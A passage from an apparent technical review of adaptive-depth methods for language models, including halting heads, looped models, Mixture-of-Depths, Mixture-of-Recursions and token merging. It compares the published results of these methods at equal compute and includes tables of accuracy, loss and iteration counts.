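fixed weights: Σₜ πₜ · ℓₜ

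The most successful weights for the six iterations were 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, which favor the early ones. After training, the researchers added a simple confidence rule that stopped iterating once the model's preferred answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach each accuracy level, over three training runs. In the jointly trained models, π is the same set of weights.

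| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | Same depth for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Equal fixed weights | Confidence | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Early-favoring fixed weights | Same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Early-favoring fixed weights | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Joint training, one-layer head | Halting head | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
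| Joint training, two-layer head | Halting head | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

With early-favoring weights and the confidence rule, the model reached 99 percent accuracy in about 1.5 iterations on average. It needed 3.5 iterations to match that accuracy when every expression ran to the same depth, so stopping each expression separately saved more than half the iterations. Comparing 1.5 with the maximum of six would overstate this saving, because the weighting alone made the model accurate at shallower depths. Stronger weighting toward the first iteration made the later states less accurate.

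The jointly trained models did worse than the early-favoring model run at a uniform depth. To find out why, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models, so that their states and predictions could no longer change, and fitted new halting heads to them. On a frozen model trained with fixed weights, the new heads stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy, which showed that they could learn a good rule. On a frozen model from joint training, the new heads did no better than the original one, so the fault lay mainly in the states that joint training had produced.

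One jointly trained model reached only 76 percent accuracy even when every expression ran for all six iterations, so stopping too early can't explain the errors. The jointly trained heads had learned to stop later on expressions with more operators, but the extra iterations weren't useful. The same was true of ANIRA on problems of unfamiliar sizes.

Popescu and colleagues also trained new heads to predict whether another iteration would lower the loss, which is the right target in principle and the one Ouro's head uses in its second training stage. These heads stopped later than heads trained on the usual objective and gave no better trade-off between accuracy and depth.

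The advantage of fixed weights was smaller on a second task, deciding whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The fixed-weight models reached 99.0 to 99.6 percent accuracy with 1.2 to 1.3 iterations, and the jointly trained models reached 98.7 to 99.6 percent with 1.4 to 2.4 iterations. Popescu and colleagues don't take their results as evidence against learned halting in principle. ANIRA's deciders also train jointly with the rest of the model and worked well on expressions with up to 16 operators. But ANIRA trained for 250,000 steps instead of 40,000, could use more iterations, and learned from one sampled depth per token instead of a weighted average over all depths. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

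Whatever the training method, it is useful to test the states at forced depths before adding a stopping rule. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) follows this order, and its learned stopping rule gave a negative result when the researchers tested it on a working loop. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* compares ways of weighting the iterations' losses in larger models trained on text.

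### From synthetic tasks to written problems

The synthetic tasks show that a model can learn to give harder problems more iterations without difficulty labels, and that a simple rule can turn this into fewer iterations at the same accuracy, but they don't establish that the same is possible on natural text. Every arithmetic expression has one correct answer, so low confidence means the model hasn't finished computing it. In ordinary text, confidence can also be low because several continuations are reasonable, and a confidence rule would then run extra iterations that don't help. The size of the saving also depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. Popescu and colleagues used equal numbers of expressions at each level of difficulty, and nobody knows the mix for the tokens in a book or a conversation.

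Specialized training may also matter. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary transformers on short family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relationships, such as "son" and "sister", into a one-word answer. The logit lens was used to find the layer at which the answer emerged. In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier when there were few relationships to combine than when there were many. Most smaller models showed little difference. The pattern became clearer after further training on the stories, and was strongest in models trained without any attempt to preserve their general language ability.

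Moosa and colleagues tested their deciders on natural language by adding them to a looped version of Llama 3.2 that runs eight iterations. They trained the model on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text and evaluated it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems with two harder versions that add one or two clauses to each question.

| Version | Accuracy, all 8 iterations | Accuracy, early decider | Iterations, early decider | Accuracy, running decider | Iterations, running decider |
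|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One added clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two added clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell to about an eighth of its original level, but neither decider used more iterations per answer token on the harder problems, and both used slightly fewer on the hardest version. The running decider used about half the iterations of the full model and lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on the standard problems. The comparison doesn't include the same model running every token for four or six iterations, so it doesn't show whether choosing a depth for each token contributed to that saving.

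A flat allocation isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model writes out its working, an added clause may require more steps without making any single token harder, so the extra computation comes from writing more tokens. The model may also be unable to solve the hardest problems at any depth up to eight, in which case more iterations would be wasted. Moosa and colleagues describe the added clauses as a coarse measure that doesn't capture the difficulty of individual tokens.

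Looped models without ANIRA's deciders behave similarly. Olszowiec and colleagues compared five levels of competition mathematics in eight looped models. The easiest and hardest levels differed by less than 0.08 in the average number of times a token's top prediction changed during the loop, and by less than three percentage points in the share of tokens whose states settled. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7 changes per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

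If only a few tokens in each answer require calculation, averaging over whole answers could hide differences in depth. This may explain why Csordás and colleagues, who averaged over whole answers, found no differences, while Curth and colleagues, who measured a single answer token, found some. Testing this explanation on word problems would require a measure of difficulty for each token of natural language, which Moosa and colleagues name as an important next step.

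## Models trained to spend unevenly, compared at equal compute

Ordinary text doesn't show how much computation each token requires, but researchers can do without that information by comparing whole models. They train one model that gives every token the same depth and another that varies it, allow both the same total computation, and compare their losses. The total loss includes effects that measurements on single tokens miss, such as how a token's keys and values help the model predict later tokens. However, the two models usually differ in other ways too, so it can be hard to tell what caused a gain.

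### Training compute, compute per token and parameters

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as prediction alone, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as the prediction itself. For a standard model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

With C fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same C and fit a curve of loss against size. The curve is roughly U-shaped, because a small model can't make full use of the text and a very large one is trained on too little of it. The lowest point is the best loss a design can reach with that C. A fair comparison uses each design's lowest point, because the result at a single size could depend on which design that size suits.

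*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter for standard models. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 220 million parameters can train on 4.5 billion tokens, which is close to that ratio.

Two models trained with equal compute can still differ in compute per token, which determines how much computation they need in use, and in parameter count, which determines how much memory they need. In a standard model, the number of parameters largely fixes the compute per token. A model that skips layers uses fewer operations per token than a standard model of the same size, and a looped model uses more. A model that spends compute unevenly can therefore have many more or many fewer parameters than a standard model trained with the same compute.

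### How Mixture-of-Depths chooses tokens

Most later comparisons build on Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024. At certain layers, a router multiplies each token's state xᵢ by a learned vector w to get a score rᵢ = w · xᵢ. The layer then processes only the k tokens with the highest scores in the sequence:

xᵢ becomes xᵢ + rᵢ · f(selected tokens)ᵢ if rᵢ is among the k highest scores

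xᵢ stays the same otherwise

Here f is the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Multiplying the layer's output by the score lets the router learn, because training raises a token's score when the output at that token helps lower the loss.

A fixed k keeps all matrix sizes constant, which suits current processors. If k is an eighth of the sequence length, the feed-forward part does an eighth of its usual work. Attention compares the k tokens only with each other, so computing the attention scores takes one sixty-fourth of the usual operations.

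Besides the predictor described earlier, Raposo and colleagues tried an extra training loss to avoid ranking tokens against later ones during generation. The extra loss pushes the scores of selected tokens above a threshold and the others below it, so the model only has to compare each score with the threshold. This changed the main loss by 0.2 to 0.3 percent, while the separate predictor didn't affect it. On 256,000 held-out sequences, about 500 million tokens, selecting tokens with the predictor instead of by highest score made the results only slightly worse. The benefit of Mixture-of-Depths therefore doesn't depend on information about future tokens.

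### What Mixture-of-Depths gained

Raposo and colleagues first trained many versions with 6 × 10¹⁸ operations each. They routed tokens at every layer or every other layer, and let each routed layer process between 12.5 and 95 percent of the tokens. Routing at every other layer was crucial. With that arrangement, results improved gradually as the share fell to 12.5 percent, or 256 tokens in a sequence of 2,048, and got worse below that. In the best version, a token went through 56 percent of the layers on average.

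The Mixture-of-Depths paper then compared models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters at training budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Its method improved the log-probability of the text by up to 1.5 percent over standard models trained with the same compute. On a loss of 3 nats, that would be 0.045 nats.

The best Mixture-of-Depths models used as many operations per token as the best standard models, so they must have had more parameters. The table gives rough figures for the smallest budget, counting only the weights in the layers.

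| Model | Parameters | Operations per token, relative to standard | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 220 million | 1 | 4.5 billion |
| Mixture-of-Depths, same size | 220 million | 0.56 | 8.1 billion |
| Mixture-of-Depths, same operations per token | 390 million | 1 | 4.5 billion |

A Mixture-of-Depths model of the same size as the best standard model did slightly better and ran each training step over 60 percent faster. Training took about as long in total, because the faster model used the same compute budget to take more steps and so learned from more text. A user would get equal quality with much less computation per token. The best model overall was a larger Mixture-of-Depths model. It had no advantage over the best standard model in operations per token or amount of training text, but it had nearly twice as many parameters.

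The remaining explanations for the 1.5 percent improvement are that the model gave more computation to the tokens that needed it, or that it simply had more parameters. Extra parameters can help even when a model doesn't use all of them on any one token, as in mixture-of-experts models. Raposo and colleagues didn't include a model with the same number of parameters that uses the same amount of computation on every token. They did find that the gains from Mixture-of-Depths and mixture-of-experts add up, which makes the parameter explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

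To test the choice of tokens, they trained a version with random scores. It did drastically worse than both ordinary Mixture-of-Depths and the standard model, so skipping layers without regard to the token is harmful. But this was a harsh control. Nothing in a token's state indicates which layers will process it, so the model can't learn to compensate for the skipped layers. If the random scores also multiplied the layer's output, as scores do in the formula, they added noise too. Skipping tokens in a fixed pattern would have been a gentler control, and comparing that with the learned router would better measure the value of choosing well.

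In what they call preliminary analyses, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens that went through more of the routed layers tended to have predictions with higher entropy. They interpret this as a possible sign that the router picks difficult tokens, but they don't report how strong the relationship is. Even a strong relationship with difficulty wouldn't show that these tokens benefit more from extra computation.

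### Experts that do nothing

One way to combine the two methods is to let a mixture-of-experts router send tokens to an expert that does nothing. Raposo and colleagues found that this worked better than reducing the capacity of ordinary experts and dropping the tokens that didn't fit.

LongCat-Flash, a released model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the same idea. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), the router picks the same number of experts for every token, but some experts return their input unchanged, so a token that gets more of these uses fewer operations. The number of active parameters ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion per token and averages about 27 billion, so even the minimum is more than two-thirds of the average. Attention still runs on every token, so no keys or values are missing when later tokens attend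 to earlier ones.

Without adjustment, the router uses the do-nothing experts too little, as the theory predicts, because a little more computation rarely hurts a prediction and the model isn't penalized for using it. The LongCat team therefore adjusts the router's scores during training to keep the average number of working experts at its target. The average settled within 1 percent of the target after about 20 billion tokens, but the number still varied widely from token to token, with a standard deviation of about 3 around a mean of 8.

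In a smaller test, the LongCat team compared a model that gave each token 8 working experts with one that picked 12 experts per token, on average 8 working and 4 that do nothing. The first used 6 billion parameters on every token, and the second used between 4.2 and 7.0 billion. The second had a consistently lower validation loss at the same compute. Do-nothing experts have no weights, so the two models should also have almost the same number of parameters. This removes the main doubt about Mixture-of-Depths. But the test didn't include a model with a random number of working experts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the number to the token rather than just varying it.

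LongCat-Flash's allocation of computation doesn't match intuitions about difficulty. The model used more working experts on English text than on Chinese or mathematical text. In its first layer, it gave less computation to numbers, punctuation and function words. The router may be making a mistake, or numbers may gain little from extra experts at that layer. The measurements don't show which explanation is right because they don't include how much each token benefits from an additional expert.

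The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) groups LongCat-Flash with other designs that vary the number of experts per token, for example by using every expert whose score exceeds a threshold. It also mentions a successor, LongCat-2.0, in discussing how to run dense and expert layers in parallel on specialized chips, which affects speed rather than how many experts a token uses.

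### Routing tokens through a loop

Looped models have fewer parameters than standard models with the same compute per token, so if a looped model that uses more compute on some tokens than others does better than a standard one, extra parameters can't be the reason.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the routing of Mixture-of-Depths to a looped model. All tokens go through the first iteration, and a router then picks which continue to the next. A token that stops can't return. With three iterations, the first processes all tokens, the second two-thirds and the third one-third, so tokens average two iterations each. At each iteration, tokens attend only to others that are still active. The model trains under this restriction, so it avoids the mismatch that harmed other looped models when researchers hid the deeper keys and values.

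The table compares these models with a standard model and with looped models that run every token through every iteration. "Routed" means the router picks the tokens again at each iteration.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Training tokens | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 315 million | 16.5 | 20 billion | 2.782 |
| 2 iterations, uniform | 167 million | 16.5 | 20 billion | 2.808 |
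| 2 iterations, routed | 167 million | 16.5 | 27 billion | 2.751 |
| 2 iterations, routed | 167 million | 12.3 | 20 billion | 2.775 |
| 3 iterations, uniform | 118 million | 16.5 | 20 billion | 2.847 |
| 3 iterations, routed | 118 million | 16.5 | 30 billion | 2.793 |
| 3 iterations, routed | 118 million | 11.0 | 20 billion | 2.825 |
| 4 iterations, uniform | 98 million | 16.5 | 19 billion | 2.878 |
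| 4 iterations, routed | 98 million | 16.5 | 30 billion | 2.820 |

With two iterations, the routed model beat the standard one at equal training compute, although it had little more than half the parameters. Some of its lead came from training on more text with the same compute. When both trained on 20 billion tokens, it was still slightly ahead and used 25 percent less compute. With three or four iterations, the routed models did better than the uniform looped models but worse than the standard one.

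Among the two-iteration models trained on 20 billion tokens, the routed model had a lower loss than the uniform one, although half its tokens skipped the second iteration. Giving more computation to the tokens that need it can't explain this, because no token received more than it would have in the uniform model. Bae and colleagues suggest that updating and attending to only the tokens still active at an iteration may help. The router's scores also scale each iteration's output, which may help on its own. A routed model can therefore beat a uniform one for reasons other than allocating computation well.

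The standard model may also have been a weak opponent. It trained on 63 tokens per parameter, about three times the usual ratio, so a larger standard model would probably have used the same budget better. (The budget works out at 2.6 operations per parameter and token, so it seems to count only the prediction and not the rest of training. This affects all the models in the same way.)

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues varied the model size, using three iterations and three compute budgets. The routed models had about a third as many parameters as the standard models they were compared with. The routed model did worse at the smallest size, where the standard model had 135 million parameters. When the standard model had 360 million or more, the routed model matched it and often beat it, mainly at the low and middle budgets.

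The method of choosing tokens had a large effect, and one version did worse than uniform spending. In that version, the router set each token's number of iterations once, before the loop began. With three iterations and the full budget, its loss was 2.916, compared with 2.847 for the uniform looped model, even though it trained on 50 percent more text. The early decision may not be the only cause, because this version also had trouble keeping the number of tokens at each depth near its target.

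### Ouro and AdaPonderLM

Ouro doesn't provide an equal-compute test of uneven spending, because its training runs every token through all four iterations. In the first stage, the model minimizes

Σₜ pₜ · ℓₜ − β · H(p)

where ℓₜ is the loss after iteration t, pₜ is the halting head's probability of stopping there, and H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities. Computing this sum requires the loss at every iteration, however unlikely the head considers it. Zeng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with Token-Level Adaptive Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that such methods save computation only when the model is in use. Any advantage that Ouro has over standard models of its size therefore comes from looping and from its training data, and the value of its halting head is a separate question.

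*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a looped model that learns from the start of training when to stop iterating on each token. Each iteration runs the entire transformer. The model then averages the vocabulary vectors, weighted by its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the token's input vector and runs again. After each iteration, a small network gives every token a value between 0 and 1. If the value falls below 0.0001, the token stops, and later iterations reuse its last keys and values. To make some tokens stop, a penalty pushes down the lowest tenth of these values.

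The savings are small. The comparison model, PonderLM, works in the same way but runs every token for the full four passes.

| Parameters | Passes, AdaPonderLM | Loss, AdaPonderLM | Loss, PonderLM with 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.8 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| 410 million | 3.8 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.7 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 2.8 billion | 3.8 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The two larger models started from trained PonderLM models, while the smaller ones trained from scratch. The loss didn't change at the larger sizes, but average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points when the prompts included no examples.

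Song and colleagues also tested the stopping rule at equal compute by changing how many tokens continue at each iteration in the trained 410-million-parameter model. They compared the learned schedule with a "uniform" one, which keeps the same share of tokens each time, and a "geometric" one, which reduces the share by a constant factor. With the same average number of active tokens, the learned schedule had the lowest loss and the uniform one the highest. They conclude that the model gives computation to the right tokens.

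The test doesn't support that conclusion, because all three schedules drop the tokens that the same small networks give the lowest values. The schedules differ in how many tokens stop at each iteration, and none of them picks tokens at random or by another rule. The uniform schedule still stops tokens at different depths, so it isn't a uniform-depth baseline. The learned schedule also had an advantage because the model had trained with it.

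Another AdaPonderLM experiment does include uniform depth. With up to five iterations per token and about 10 percent of the token updates removed, the adaptive model had a loss of 2.729. Running every token for five iterations gave 2.725, and running every token for four gave 2.728. The adaptive model averaged about 4.5 iterations per token, so a uniform depth of four had practically the same loss with less computation.

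The tokens that ran longest tended to be difficult. Average loss was about 1.0 nats for tokens that stopped at the second step and about 2.5 for those that stopped at the fourth. But tokens that stopped at the first step had a higher loss than those that stopped at the second, so the stopping rule doesn't simply sort tokens by difficulty.

### A variable number of hidden steps before each token

Zeng and colleagues give a model extra steps before it produces each token. They call these steps a latent chain of thought, because the model works in its internal states instead of writing words. Each step is another pass through the transformer, and a router gives the probability gₖ of continuing after step k. As with a halting head, these probabilities combine into the chance of reaching each later step, and the model stops running steps for a token when that chance falls below a threshold. It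 then predicts from an average of the token's states at the steps it ran, weighted by the probability of stopping at each.

Training would be very slow if each token's first step had to wait for all the steps of the tokens before it. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by letting a token at step k attend only to steps 1 to k of earlier tokens, so the model can process each step for the whole sequence at once. Stopped tokens skip later steps during training too, so the model saves training compute, unlike Ouro.

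To encourage stopping, Zeng and colleagues add a penalty at each step, proportional to

gₖ · (pₖ)¹⁰

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. At a probability of 0.9 the second factor is 0.35, and at 0.5 it is 0.001. The penalty therefore discourages extra steps almost entirely on tokens the model already predicts with confidence. This is the safe part of a difficulty-based policy, but the penalty does almost nothing to stop the model from spending extra steps on a random serial number. On Wikipedia text, the easiest tokens ran zero to one extra steps on average, and the hardest ran close to the maximum.

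As motivation, Zeng and colleagues measured how much a further step changed the probability of the correct token in a model without a router. The probability rose substantially when it started low, rose less when it started higher, and fell for some tokens when it was already near 1. This comes closer to measuring marginal benefit than comparing losses would. But some of the pattern would appear even if a step changed the probabilities at random, because a probability near 0 has more room to rise and one near 1 has more room to fall.

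The main equal-compute comparison trained two models on 26 billion tokens each. A 410-million-parameter model that could make up to four passes per token used 2.27 × 10²⁰ training operations, and a standard 1.4-billion-parameter model used 2.18 × 10²⁰. The smaller model's average accuracy on nine tests was 48.1 percent without examples and 47.9 percent with five, compared with 47.7 and 47.5 percent for the larger one. Equal quality with less than a third of the parameters is useful where memory is limited. But the training compute implies that the smaller model averaged about 3.5 passes per token, so most of the result comes from repeating passes rather than from varying their number.

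Another comparison better isolates the router's effect. A 70-million-parameter model with up to five extra steps had a loss of 2.671 when every token ran all five. With the router, the model skipped 12.4 percent of the extra steps and had a loss of 2.670. It skipped about 10 percent of all passes, counting the first, which no token can skip. Four router designs gave losses between 2.670 and 2.675, so the difference of 0.001 is too small to count as an improvement. The comparison also lacks a model that runs every token for four extra steps.

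Zeng and colleagues also trained a Mixture-of-Recursions model with 410 million parameters and four iterations. They compared it with a looped model that ran every token four times and used 13 percent more training compute. With no examples in the prompt, the Mixture-of-Recursions model's average accuracy was 44.9 percent and the looped model's was 46.1 percent. With five examples, the two were almost equal, at 46.3 and 46.4 percent. In this replication, routing saved computation but didn't produce the lead over uniform looping that Bae and colleagues had found.

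### Why larger units need compute per byte

A model can vary how much text it processes in each compute-heavy step, instead of how many layers it applies to each token. An ordinary tokenizer already does this crudely. A common word is one token and takes one pass through the model, while a rare word of the same length may be four tokens and take four passes. Standard models therefore use the same amount of compute on every token, but the amount per byte of text varies.

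Compute per token is a misleading measure for such designs. If the units become twice as long, the model does half as much work on a text even though its compute per token stays the same. Dividing the computation by the number of bytes solves this problem, as bits per byte (BPB) does for the loss, since a text has the same number of bytes however a model splits it up. The main part of the computation is then

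operations per byte ≈ 2N / T

where T is the average number of bytes per unit.

The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni et al., 2024) reads and predicts individual bytes but does most of its computation on longer units. A small encoder combines bytes into units, a large transformer processes the units, and a small decoder predicts the bytes. A separate small model estimates the entropy of each next byte, and a new unit begins wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. After the first letters of a long word, the rest is usually easy to guess, so it shares one step of the large transformer. A random serial number is unpredictable throughout, so nearly every digit gets its own step, even though the extra computation doesn't make the digits easier to predict.

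Raising the entropy threshold makes the units longer without changing the number of parameters. Limisiewicz and colleagues used this to train 988 models with average unit lengths from 1 to 12 bytes, at compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget and unit length, they found the best model size as described above. The best ratio of training data to parameters was nearly constant at about 60 bytes per parameter, whereas the best number of tokens per parameter depended on token length.

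Longer units free up computation for a larger model or more training text, but lengthening them helps only up to a point. The best average length for English fell from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹, so larger budgets favored shorter units and more computation per byte. Similarly, among ordinary tokenizers, a common one with 4.57 bytes per token was best at small budgets, but a version with 3.71 was better by 0.001 BPB at the largest. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter units help because they let the model do more computation on the same text.

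That advantage could disappear once the compute for running the trained model also counts, so they also compared models that use equal compute per byte when running. A 3.3-billion-parameter model with 4-byte units and a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 8-byte units both needed about 2.1 × 10⁹ operations per byte. The smaller model, which takes more steps to process the same text, scored 70.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The larger one scored 68.6 percent.

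These results concern the average length of the units, but the same experiments also allow a rough comparison of entropy-based boundaries with an ordinary tokenizer. At 10²⁰ operations, the best entropy-based model reached 0.960 BPB on English, while the ordinary tokenizer reached 0.946. The difference may shrink or reverse with scale. At 2 × 10²¹ operations, the formula that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to the entropy-based models gives about 0.84, and the best ordinary tokenizer reached 0.847. The entropy-based models may also have been at a disadvantage because Limisiewicz and colleagues removed a component of the original Byte Latent Transformer that could have interfered with the unit lengths.

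The best unit length also depends on the language. At 10²⁰ operations, it was 3.7 bytes for English and 8.1 for Hindi, which needs about 2.6 times as many bytes to express the same content. Existing tokenizers tend to make units too long in well-resourced languages and too short in others. Some of the waste in a standard model may therefore come from how its tokenizer divides computation between languages.

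### Merging tokens at equal compute and equal size

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptMoE*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, merge ordinary tokens rather than bytes. A few initial layers process every token. The model then compares each token with the one before it and calculates the probability of a boundary:

pₙ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₙ, kₙ₋₁))

where qₙ and kₙ₋₁ are learned transformations of the two tokens' states. If the states are similar, the probability is low and the tokens merge into one unit, called a concept. A new concept begins when the probability is at least 0.5. The large middle part of the model processes only the concepts, and the last few layers return to individual tokens. An extra loss keeps the average number of tokens per concept near a target.

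The comparison is unusually well controlled. Merging tokens into concepts saves computation, which Huang and colleagues use to process each concept more heavily. In one setup, each concept contains 16/9 tokens on average and gets 16/9 times as much computation as a token in the standard model. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so Huang and colleagues can change the number of weights used per token or concept without changing the total. The two models therefore match in parameters, training text and operations, except that the merged model needs fewer operations for attention scores. Huang and colleagues criticize an earlier design, Dynamic Large Concept Models, because its parameters doubled when they matched its operations to those of the baseline.

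With 12 billion parameters, merging lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.992 to 1.990 and raised the average benchmark score from 35.6 to 36.4. With 24 billion, the loss fell from 1.851 to 1.844 and the score rose from 50.0 to 50.9. Reasoning and mathematics scores improved most at the larger size, while scores on knowledge questions fell very slightly. The 0.007-nat drop in loss is small next to the differences in the other comparisons, but it has fewer alternative explanations.

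Huang and colleagues report much larger gains for a model with 90 billion parameters. It gained 5.5 points when they converted it to concepts partway through training, and 6.4 points when they trained it with concepts from the start. Both versions also ran eight of their layers twice. A converted version that used the saved computation for additional experts, without repeating layers, gained only 0.4 points. The comparison has no model that repeats layers without merging, so most of the larger gains may come from the repetition. However, merging freed the computation for that repetition, so the operations per token stayed the same.

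Merging too many tokens made the model worse. With an average of four tokens per concept, the training loss was 0.013 nats higher than the standard model's, and the benchmark score fell from 50.0 to 47.7. Huang and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 2 tokens per concept for typical training text. Most models of this kind support only one target average, but *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) describes a version of ConceptMoE that can switch between several.

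To test whether it matters where the boundaries fall, Huang and colleagues trained another model that merged every two consecutive tokens regardless of content.

| Merging | Training loss relative to no merging (nats) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.6 |
| Learned boundaries, about two tokens per concept | −0.004 | 36.4 |
| Every two tokens | +0.010 | 34.2 |

Equal-length concepts were worse than no merging, and learned ones were better, so the benefit depended on placing the boundaries well. Equal-length merging is a stronger test than the random routing in Mixture-of-Depths, because the model can adapt to a predictable pattern during training. But it also joins largely unrelated tokens, such as the end of one sentence and the start of the next. The difference of 0.014 nats therefore combines the harm from mixing unrelated content with the harm from giving the wrong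 tokens less computation.

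## How much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens

A model that varies its depth by token can beat a uniform-depth baseline even if it chooses badly which tokens get more depth. Training may have taught it to predict well after only a few iterations, which would help just as much if every token ran to the same depth. Researchers can isolate the effect of the choices by keeping the model and the number of tokens at each depth fixed, and changing only which tokens get which depth.

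Wu, Heo and Tan of Apple ran this test in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, which is also the source of the earlier results on hidden and reused keys and values.

### The models and the baseline

Wu, Heo and Tan trained looped models from scratch at four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and parts of Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of books, scientific writing and structured data. Each model has three equal groups of layers, with two layers per group in the smallest model and eight in the largest. The first and last groups run once, and the middle group runs up to eight times. They trained most configurations three times with different random seeds.

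The baseline has no halting head. During training, it runs each sequence for a random number of iterations, eight on average. At inference, it runs every token for a fixed number of iterations that the researchers choose. Its depth curve shows its loss at each number of iterations. The researchers read this curve at the halting model's average depth, interpolating when that average isn't a whole number.

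Small differences need care because scoring the same weights on a different type of processor changed the result by up to 0.0045 BPB, although comparisons within one scoring session are more precise. The figures below are for Common Corpus unless stated otherwise. They come from scoring whole texts in one pass, where stopped tokens still supply all their keys and values.

### Why a head that predicts four iterations runs eight

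Wu, Heo and Tan compared two ways of training a halting head. Let hₜ be a token's state after iteration t, pₜ the head's probability of stopping there, and ℓ(h) the loss of the prediction made from state h. The two training losses are

mixture loss: ℓ(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₈h₈) + β · KL(p ‖ π)

per-iteration loss: p₁ℓ(h₁) + p₂ℓ(h₂) + … + p₈ℓ(h₈) + β · KL(p ‖ π)

Here π is a preset distribution that makes each iteration three quarters as likely as the one before, which gives an average depth of 3.1, and β sets how strongly training pulls the head toward π. The mixture loss blends the eight states and scores one prediction from the blend, much as Adaptive Computation Time does. The per-iteration loss scores a prediction from every state, as PonderNet does. Popescu and colleagues called this loss joint training in their arithmetic experiments.

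Heads trained with the mixture loss saved almost no computation. The table shows their realized depth when each token stops at a cumulative halting probability of 90 percent.

| Parameters | Expected depth | Realized depth |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.81 | 7.86 |
| 370 million | 3.74 | 7.76 |
| 770 million | 3.63 | 7.67 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.61 | 7.61 |

An example token in the paper shows how this happens. The head gives it a 33 percent chance of stopping after the first iteration, 15 percent after the second, and 18 percent after the eighth, with the rest in between, for an average of 3.7 iterations. But a token exits only when the running total of these probabilities reaches 90 percent. This token's total is 82 percent after the seventh iteration, so it runs all eight. Any token with more than 10 percent of its probability on the last iteration will also run to the end, whatever its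 average.

The trained heads put more probability on late iterations than the preset distribution does. The preset distribution isn't the cause, since its cumulative probability passes 90 percent at the sixth iteration.

Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop earlier, but it also makes the loss worse relative to the baseline at the same depth. In the 370-million-parameter model, a threshold of 80 percent gave a realized depth of 6.7 and a loss 0.009 BPB worse than the baseline. At 50 percent, the realized depth was 3.0 and the loss was 0.168 BPB worse. Sampling each token's stopping point from the head's probabilities does achieve the expected depth, but the same model's loss was then 0.198 BPB worse than the baseline.

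### Training the states that tokens stop at

The mixture loss fails because it is never computed on the state that an exit rule uses. Wu, Heo and Tan showed this by running all eight iterations and decoding only the last state instead of the blend. In models trained with the mixture loss, this raised the loss by 0.17 to 0.20 BPB, most of the 0.24 BPB gap between the smallest and largest models. The loss did not rise in models trained with the per-iteration loss.

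The per-iteration loss wasn't enough by itself. With β at 0.01, tokens in the 370-million-parameter model still ran more than six iterations even when the rule stopped them at 5 percent of their probability. For a token whose losses are known, the probabilities that minimize the per-iteration loss are

pₜ ∝ πₜ · exp(−ℓ(hₜ) / β)

Suppose another iteration would lower the loss by 0.05 nats. At β = 0.01, this multiplies that iteration's weight by 148, so the head favors late iterations even if they barely help. The factor falls to 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 1.05 at β = 1, where there is little pressure on the head to treat tokens differently. The experiments match this pattern. With β at 1, nearly all tokens stopped at the same iteration, so the average depth was within 0.011 of a whole number at every threshold tested.

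Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the early states, but only with the per-iteration loss. The table gives BPB when every token runs for a single iteration.

| Parameters | Training loss | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | Mixture | 1.813 | 1.851 |
| 140 million | Per-iteration | 1.711 | 1.317 |
| 370 million | Mixture | 1.610 | 1.608 |
| 370 million | Per-iteration | 1.430 | 1.158 |

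In a single run on FineWeb-Edu at the smallest size, the same contrast appeared at two to four iterations, but at one iteration the higher β helped both kinds of model about equally.

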